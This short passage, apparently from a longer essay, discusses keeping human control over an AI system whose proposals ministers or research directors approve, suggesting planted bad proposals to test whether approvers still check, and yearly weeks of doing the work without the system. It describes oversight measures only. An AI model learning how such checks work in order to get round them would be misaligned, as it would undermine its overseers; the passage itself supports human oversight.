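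If a minister or a research director approves 98 percent of an AI system's proposals, the proposals may be good or the person may have stopped reading them. The organisation could find out by planting bad proposals among the real ones. Someone who catches nine out of ten of the planted proposals is still in control, even if they approve 98 percent of the real ones. Catching only one in ten would show that they are signing without checking. The ministry could also do all four steps without the system for one week a year. If its officials could no longer produce a usable rule, the minister would have lost the practical ability to take the work back.
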